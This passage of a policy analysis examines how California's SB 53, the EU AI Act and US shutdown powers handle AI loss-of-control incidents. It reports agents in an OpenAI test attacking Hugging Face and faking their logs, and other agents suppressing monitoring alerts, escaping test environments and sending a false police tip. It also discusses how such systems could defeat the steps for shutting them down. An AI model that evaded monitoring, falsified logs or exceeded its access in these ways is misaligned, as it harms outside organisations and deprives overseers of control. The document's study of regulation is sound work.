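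The rule on catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the intrusion. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law describes both kinds of conduct. But nothing in the accounts of the intrusion suggests harm on the scale the law requires, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The intrusion clearly involved a loss of control in the ordinary sense, though the law does not define the term, and again no one was injured.

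The remaining definition, deception, is the only one under which harmless behaviour can be reportable. Agents that fake their activity logs are arguably deceiving their developer to subvert its monitoring. The law exempts such deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", though KQED and Mission Local both take it to exclude whatever happens during an evaluation. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so if the state relied on this exemption, it interpreted it broadly.

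A better argument for the state's position is that the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents were looking for test answers and the target company stopped them without help, so they were a long way from killing 50 people. But hundreds of agents cooperated, hid some of what they did and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this meets the standard. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for the law, still said it was "unclear" whether the intrusion was reportable.

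Under SB 53, the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and has obvious reasons to decide that it has not. Boone describes a later case, in which OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The law's exemption for evaluations would be even harder to invoke here because the agents were not being tested. Whether OpenAI filed a report about the agents with the state is confidential.

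### Why injury is a late signal

Agents can escape their developer's control, spread to other systems and do a lot there before anyone is hurt. Except under the deception rule, SB 53 doesn't require developers to report any of this until someone is hurt. Under a similar law, the pharmacy in the steroid case would have had to report patients with meningitis but not vials that failed a sterility test.

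Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on factors largely unrelated to how badly control has failed. The agents guessed that an AI company had the answers they wanted. If they had guessed a hospital's server instead, the same failure of control might have interrupted someone's treatment, and OpenAI would then have had to report it. The intrusion was a near miss, a limited harm that showed how easily a larger one could have happened. An injury trigger excludes most near misses, although they are the least harmful warnings a regulator can get.

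Property damage is also a poor signal at the law's $1 billion threshold. An agent could destroy $900 million of property without triggering a report, as long as it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer. The threshold is close to the rough line Stix and colleagues draw between deviation and bounded loss of control, so the state would receive reports of property damage only around the point where containment is already hard.

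An injury trigger does have advantages. Everyone can agree on whether an injury has occurred, and a late report is still useful if the harm is spreading slowly, as it was in 2012. But an injury trigger serves the law's stated purpose badly, because the legislature found that timely reporting is essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

A better reporting trigger alone would not have been enough in July, because the deadline was also too long. If OpenAI had been required to report and had discovered the intrusion only on 21 July, the day the incident became public, it would have had until 5 August to report. That is at least 20 days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion. Even a 24-hour deadline is long compared with an attack that lasts hours, though a warning within a day could protect the next target.

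The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but a more believable one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). SB 53 would not have shortened the delay, because nobody was injured and the deadline would not have started until Anthropic noticed what had happened. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not have used enough computing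 power to count as a frontier model.

Other incidents in 2026 also fell outside the law. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta later reported that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the public learned only months later. If the state had heard of that case soon after it happened, it would have known about agents attacking outsiders weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The public does not know when OpenAI itself found out, so it is unclear whether the company could have reported the case that early.

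By late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had none, and Meta's later disclosure confirmed this. As long as reporting is voluntary, the public knows most about the companies most willing to disclose failures.

### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking or reading confidential data, during training and evaluation. OpenAI also asked for stricter security rules at every stage of development.

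This would address the failure in July more directly than a new deadline would, because a company can only report what it notices. It may also suit OpenAI commercially. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Darren Kimura, the chief executive of another company, warned that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. This possible advantage is a reason to look closely at which companies the rule would cover, but it doesn't make monitoring a bad idea, because the models that escaped were in development and an outsider would have had no way to watch them.

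On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the intrusion under existing state law, in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which relays reports by the Guardian and the BBC, says Bonta accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", a count the Guardian's report does not break down. The state wants civil penalties and an order to change how OpenAI does business. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

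The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about safety. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and its strengthened safeguards.

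The suit is fair evidence that ordinary law still applies to a company like OpenAI. The company is identifiable, has money and operates in a state with working courts, so assumptions (5) and (6) and part of (1) hold. Criminal law would be harder to apply, because no account suggests that anybody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but he was imagining a deliberate break-in. Bonta avoids this difficulty by targeting the company's own decisions about testing and what it told the public.

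But no court has ruled on these allegations, and the suit came four months after an intrusion that lasted days at most. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows how much officials still had to find out, since 15 states had to ask the company to explain itself. A court could not have stopped this intrusion, though it can order OpenAI to test its models differently, which might prevent the next one. The same claims would be worth much less if an intrusion closed the courts or did more damage than the company could pay for.

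The suit could also make companies more secretive. Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report about disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to publish less. A legal duty to report would weaken this incentive by making silence a violation. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, so a company might still find it cheaper to stay silent.

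### Reporting the loss of control itself

The obvious redesign is to require a report when control fails, even if nobody is hurt. On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to do this. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would extend reporting to incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

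The bill would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to a single one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). That change alone would not have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable as harm, because nobody was injured. But it would make the deception rule easier to apply, since it is much easier to argue that runaway agents show an increased risk of killing one person than of killing 50.

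Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, a commentary that endorses the bill, that the bill would also cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power specified in the current law. Bonta is co-sponsoring the bill, which takes up recommendations that the governor's administration published in November. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defended the law as strong in July but now supports amending it.

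The main objection is that the agency would be overwhelmed by trivial reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". If developers had to report every agent that exceeded its instructions, they would have to report the unrequested purchase by OpenAI's Operator and the many coding agents that changed the wrong file. Companies afraid of a penalty would report everything. An important report could then go unread for a week, which would defeat the purpose of a 24-hour deadline.

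The incidents known so far would not flood the office with reports. Even if all 80 that Bonta mentions had happened in one year, and developers had reported each one separately, the office would have received one or two reports a week. But nobody knows how many more incidents there are, and the number will grow as companies use more agents. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how the law defines loss of control. The EU code of practice, which has its own reporting duties, arguably covers even the shopping assistant.

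Lawmakers could tie the trigger to events that are fairly easy to check, such as an agent entering a system without the owner's permission, interfering with its developer's monitoring or continuing to run after an order to stop. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet the first test and, because of the faked logs, probably the second. The Operator purchase would meet none of them, and neither would the false tip to the Philadelphia police, since anybody may use a public tip form. That seems tolerable as long as the state eventually hears about such cases. Large developers already send it regular summaries of risks from internal use, and they could list minor incidents there. The tests would still miss some serious events, such as the 13-hour outage at AWS, which an agent caused while working on a system it had been assigned to fix.

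*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats how to sort incident information as one of the basic choices California must make in implementing SB 53. It explains the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so fast, governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the group now has ties to both the state and the companies.

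If the law's purpose is to gather evidence, the case for reporting near misses is stronger. Catastrophes are rare, so a law that covers only catastrophes will produce very little evidence. The first annual summary of reported incidents could be nearly empty after a year in which companies disclosed dozens of cases of losing control of their agents. A legislator who read only that summary might conclude that little had happened. The same problem would arise outside California, because New York and Illinois have modelled laws on SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

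However, reports meant as evidence for future laws have different requirements from reports meant to warn of a present danger. A researcher studying near misses wants many reports and can take months over them, while an official who has to warn the next target wants only a few, within the hour. A short first notice for events that are easy to check, followed by a fuller account, would serve both better than a single report after 15 days. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so they would not have to understand an incident fully before reporting it.

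A better trigger would still depend on the developer noticing the problem, and agents that fake logs or switch off alerts make this less likely. Victims can also provide warnings. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been expecting, five days before OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Under SB 53, members of the public can report incidents too, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review the reports that developers send. Requiring it to review reports from companies under attack as well would take little work, and in July it could have alerted the state before OpenAI knew that it had anything to report.

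## The EU AI Act on human oversight, serious incidents and powers over models

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates much more of the industry than California's reporting law, which covers a few developers and a few kinds of event. It also gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers that California's emergency office lacks. One part of the Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which organisations use for sensitive purposes such as choosing job applicants or running a power grid. Another sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". A provider is a company that puts a system or model on the market under its own name.

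EU law addresses loss of control mainly through the duties it places on companies that provide AI models. The Act only outlines these duties, and a code of practice supplies the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Companies can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

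### A person with a stop button

The European Commission publishes the current text of the Act article by article. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
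- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and providers have to build safeguards into the system only where that is technically feasible.

All of this takes time. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applications, and one recruiter has to check 400 of its decisions in an eight-hour day. The recruiter has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to spot a blank form but hardly enough to work out whether the system has undervalued a foreign degree. AI agents can leave even less time for checking. Even if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had spread their 17,000 actions over ten hours, they would have taken about one action every two seconds.

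The stop button also has to work, and stopping has to be safe. Switching off the recruiter's screening tool makes some applicants wait longer, but switching off a system that balances a power grid could cause a blackout, which is presumably why the Act asks for a "safe state". A button also stops only the copy it is connected to, not one on somebody else's server, and it can't restore a database that the agent has already deleted.

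Experiments suggest that people often oversee AI badly even when they have the time and authority to overrule it. Reed and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Artur Klingbeil, Cassandra Grützner and Philipp Schreck, which found that people followed AI advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. Expertise reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

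These studies tested advice on single cases, so they are weak evidence about how well people supervise an agent for days. But there is little reason to expect people to do better at that, since they would have far more to read and long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Article 14 recognises automation bias but only requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of it, and people can still have a bias they are aware of.

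The article sets one stronger rule, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the reviewers are overworked or absent, no action follows, whereas a system with only a stop button keeps running until somebody presses it. The same rule would suit any irreversible step by an AI agent. It would be slow, though, and lawmakers were wary of it even for faces. The EU or a member state can exempt the police and border authorities by law where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

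Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It will cover only high-risk systems, which do not include a general-purpose model that a company is testing for hacking skills. Article 14 would therefore not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even if it had been in force.

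### What counts as a serious incident

For models, the Act relies more on reporting. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
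- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is much lower than California's, because one patient's hospital stay could meet it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance counts an illness that requires or prolongs hospital treatment as serious harm to health. But the guidance (circulated in Italy as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*) covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes the separate duty on models, so model providers can't be sure the Commission would read the same words the same way.

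That separate duty is in Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Providers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. The code turns this into deadlines for a first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
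| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A provider has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, which makes sense because a cyberattack can spread faster. It must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even without proof. It then has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

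As in California, the deadline depends on what the company knows. The countdown starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI had made the connection only on 21 July, when it made its role public, the code would have given it until 26 July, ten days earlier than under California's law but still well after the attack had ended. By then some of the evidence may be gone. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants providers to keep records continuously because early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider notices it.

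The code deals with two of California's weaknesses. Signatories must look for incidents in police reports, news coverage and social media, and tell outsiders about any channels for reporting incidents directly to the company or the authorities. A company that did this properly would have read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and might have checked its own tests that day. The code also covers near misses. If one seriously undermines the provider's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the provider must update the safety report it gives the AI Office. The code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to do so, so the update is useful for learning from the near miss but may come too late to serve as a warning.

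The two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure disruption is less useful than it seems, because it applies only if the disruption is irreversible. In Stix and colleagues' bounded scenario, people eventually end the lockout of critical infrastructure, so the disruption would not be irreversible in the ordinary sense. The incident would probably have to be reported on other grounds, within 10 days if a patient died, 15 if a patient was injured, or five if it was a cyberattack.

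A cyberattack is less certain to count as a serious incident. The code gives a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but a breach is not one of the four outcomes in the Act, and under the code the Act's definitions prevail over its own. An agent that enters a company's servers, reads some files and leaves may cause a serious breach without causing a serious incident as the Act defines it. The provider would have a much clearer duty to report if the agent destroyed valuable data or exposed personal data that EU law protects.

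Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the AI Office. Under the Act's wording, whether an incident is reportable depends much on what the agents happen to damage, and perhaps even more on whether the company has already released the model they run on.

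### Models that are not yet on the market

Article 2 of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or development before release. According to the preamble, the exemption exists because the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The exemption may also help safety, because companies test models partly to find out whether they are dangerous, and they might test less if every bad result led a regulator to intervene.

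The exemption matters because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke into other organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

The Commission could argue that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that the escape reached Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI meant to run its test in a closed environment, so the escape fits this definition poorly.

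The Commission could also point to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's test. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for work before release would not cover what OpenAI did with it. A company that repeated the test with only an unreleased model could cause the same damage and have a much better defence for not reporting it.

A broader argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks like the Commission's strongest argument, since it would be strange to make providers manage the risks of development and then ignore what happens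 during it. But the duty applies only to companies that have put a model on the market, so a developer that kept all its models to itself might have no obligations to the AI Office, however capable those models were.

Apollo Research argues instead that the exemption ends once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. Training a model or experimenting with it would remain exempt, but the Act could apply once staff started using it for their ordinary work. On this reading, the AI Office would have a stronger case for authority over the agents that disabled monitoring at OpenAI than over an unreleased model in a hacking test. Apollo Research says some uncertainties remain, and no court has settled the question.

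### What the Commission can order

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on models. The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't get its enforcement powers until a year later. It therefore could not have used them when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The Commission has begun with the mildest power, a request for documents and information under Article 91. In October its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4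 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc.

If the answers do not settle whether a company has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules, lets evaluators see the weights, inspect the computers that host the model and get every kind of access that the company's own staff have. Evaluators can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what they test.

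Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In an urgent case, the detailed rules allow interim measures before formal proceedings open, such as keeping a model off the market. These measures require a risk of serious damage, and the provider must appear to have breached the Act. A provider whose model escaped despite every required precaution may not have committed a breach, and the Commission would then be unable to use interim measures when they were badly needed.

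As a last step, the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission has to show intent or negligence, tell the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to send a reply of no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

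Companies have to send all these documents digitally. If that becomes impossible, they may use registered mail, and if the post fails too, they may deliver them by hand. These alternatives cover only documents sent to the Commission, not urgent orders from the Commission to companies.

### Which powers still work after an escape

The Commission's powers over a model in internal testing are weak mainly because of the exemption. If the exemption applies, the Commission has no clear right to evaluate the model. It can still question the company about the models it already sells, and fine the company if their security or risk assessment is poor. Blocking the new model's release would not stop the test, and the agents in July did harm without any customers using them.

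Suppose a model is already running outside its provider's control and has copied its weights to rented servers in several countries, while courts and phone networks still work. This would be a bounded loss of control if people could still contain it. The Commission could order the provider to withdraw the model, and the provider could cut off every paying customer within the hour, but the copies would keep running. Article 93 is addressed to providers, so the Commission could not use it to make a data centre in another country shut them down.

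The power to evaluate would remain the most useful. The provider presumably still has the original weights, and evaluators could use them to study how the escaped copies might hide, which systems they could break into and whether any shutdown method works on them. This would require a cooperative provider and enough time, and the findings would be less reliable if the copies had changed since they escaped. Information requests would also remain useful, since the provider might be the only one who knew what the model could do.

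Taking the model off the market would help if the same fault could make thousands of other copies escape from customers' systems. But it could also leave a hospital without software it depends on, so the Commission might hesitate. The threat of a fine would mainly help before the escape, by giving the company a reason to take precautions. A fine imposed afterwards would not stop the escaped copies, and a company that owed billions in damages might be unable to pay it.

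Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that it regulates access to the market and was never meant to respond to emergencies. Its main contribution to preventing disasters should come earlier, when it makes companies assess the risk of loss of control, protect their models' weights and explain to the AI Office why a model is safe enough to sell. On this view, police forces, cybersecurity agencies and national governments should deal with an escaped model, and the Commission shouldn't be criticised for being unable to raid a data centre.

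The reply is right about the data centre but less convincing about testing, because the agents in July escaped before the law's main safeguards applied. Authorities with emergency powers would also depend on what the AI Office knows, because under the code companies send incident reports to national authorities only "as applicable". A cybersecurity agency that has to find the copies cannot wait five days for the first report.

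Lawmakers could fix part of this without making the Commission responsible for emergency response. They could end the research exemption, for reporting purposes only, as soon as a model under test enters an outside system without permission, and require the AI Office to forward the report the same day. The company could still run dangerous tests in a closed environment, and would not be fined merely because a test went wrong. The regulator would no longer depend on the company's goodwill to learn whose model it was. The company might still resent having to report the intrusion, but the outside organisation may already know about it by then, as Hugging Face did.

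## Whether US authorities could shut down an AI system

The European Commission cannot order a data centre in another country to switch off an escaped model. Many of the data centres that run the most capable models are in the United States, where the authorities could at least send someone to the site. Whether they could lawfully stop the machines there tests assumption (4), that people can physically carry out the authorities' orders.

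The most obvious way to shut down an AI system is to cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if a system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully. The white paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, uses RAND's definition of loss of control and covers only US authority over the places where American frontier models run. It does not propose a solution.

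### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Cutting the power is the last step on what Colgan and colleagues call an escalation ladder, because it is the least precise and most costly response. Different people have to act at different steps.

| Step | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
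| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its access | Developer, cloud provider | It has access that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from networks | Network carriers, internet exchanges, data centre operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
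| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers outside the US |

The government appears only in the last row, and private companies have to carry out every step before it. The first three steps depend mostly on the developer, which may lose a lot of money by shutting down its own product. The ladder also leaves out the victims, although one of them, Hugging Face, ended the July intrusion by itself.

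Officials would turn to the grid only if the earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons those steps might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act because of commercial or legal worries, or it may be unable to. The AI system may have compromised the developer's own tools, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

If each of the four steps had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all four would fail together once in 10,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could make them all fail by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible. A plan that relies on at least one step working is therefore less safe than that figure suggests.

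### When cutting the power would help

The developer can switch off an ordinary faulty agent, so nobody needs to cut the power. At the other extreme, an agent might move to new computers faster than people could find it and issue an order, in which case cutting the power would probably not work. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might also disregard the legal obstacles. The law matters most between these extremes, when the developer cannot shut down a moderately dangerous system but people can identify the hardware it is running on.

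Colgan and colleagues give an example in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model and adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for their computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments. The firm notices nothing because the agent has falsified its logs.

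It is hard to say how often such a bounded loss of control would occur. The online essay *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI* considers the possibility that AI improves so fast that nobody can resist the first seriously dangerous rogue system. But it also gives reasons to expect dangerous systems that still have weaknesses, since agents have uneven abilities, plan less well than people over long periods, and need a lot of computing power.

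The point about planning could quickly become outdated. The need for computing power matters more, since a system that can run only in a large data centre has fewer places to run. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it. If dangerous models come to run on smaller machines, a power cut will help in fewer cases.

### From the decision to the switch

If federal officials learned of the colocation case from a hospital that had been paying the agent, they would first have to find the hardware. The sites that can run a frontier model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that can train one. The developer knows which firms have licensed its model, and the firm in this case knows which building it rents space in, but the hospital may know neither. With a register of agents like the one Hadfield proposes, investigators could identify the firm, though not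 necessarily the building.

If the officials find the building and the utility cuts its power, the computers may well keep running. Data centres have backup power on site because their customers pay for a service that keeps working during blackouts. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The utility could therefore carry out its order in full without stopping the agent, at least until the fuel ran out.

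Somebody would then have to enter the building and turn off the generators or the machines, which brings the officials back to step four. If the operator cooperates, it can switch off the right machines without the utility's help. If it refuses, cutting the grid connection does not stop the machines quickly. Cutting the power is therefore a poor substitute for access to the building, and Colgan and colleagues themselves call it at best a weak backstop.

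It is also unclear who could lawfully order a utility to cut an AI system's power. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for events inside one building that endanger people thousands of miles away. Emergency powers over electricity are mostly for keeping it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for example, lets the energy secretary order power plants to run during a shortage. A utility that cut off a paying customer because an official asked it to by phone could be sued, perhaps by every other tenant in the building as well.

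More general emergency laws are not a safer legal basis for a shutdown. The Civitas Institute, a research centre, argues that Congress was not thinking of vetting AI models when it passed the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, and related emergency laws. A judge would probably be more sympathetic to an emergency order to stop a model that is attacking hospitals than to an order to vet models before release. But a utility's lawyers would want to know which law applied before the utility did anything.

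If the companies do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic way to force a shutdown. A federal judge can act quickly by issuing a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The government still needs a legal claim, the right defendant and some evidence, which is hard to get when the firm's own logs show nothing wrong. Heatmap News reports that the process could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only hours, so even an order that took one day would have come too late to stop them.

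Disconnecting the building from the internet would avoid the problem of backup power, but more companies would have to act, and a delay by any one of them could leave the agent connected. If an order had to reach eight companies, and each independently had a 90% chance of complying within an hour, the chance that all eight would do so is about 43%.

### The letter that switched off two models

In June 2026 the US government nevertheless took two frontier models offline worldwide with a single letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

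The government was worried about people misusing the models, and nobody suggested that either had escaped. The administration said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor, that the government already knew about them and that other public models had them too.

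The government published neither the order nor its legal basis, but Commerce probably relied on export control law, which lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips bound for China, but had never sent one this broad. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

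No court settled the question. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic chose to work with the government instead of suing. The government let the company give a limited group of vetted users access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

The episode shows that step three can be very fast when the developer controls the model and obeys. Anthropic acted quickly despite the uncertain legal basis. But in the colocation case, the same letter would have achieved little. The developer could have stopped serving its own customers, but it had no control over the agent. Export law is also an odd fit for an agent that an American firm runs in an American building.

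### What the shutdown proposals settle

Lawmakers have since tried to give the government a clearer power to shut down AI systems. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues instead criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

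The most detailed text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. The German broadcaster DW explains that a company would disable or slow down a number of technical processes rather than press a single button.

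Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could issue an order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

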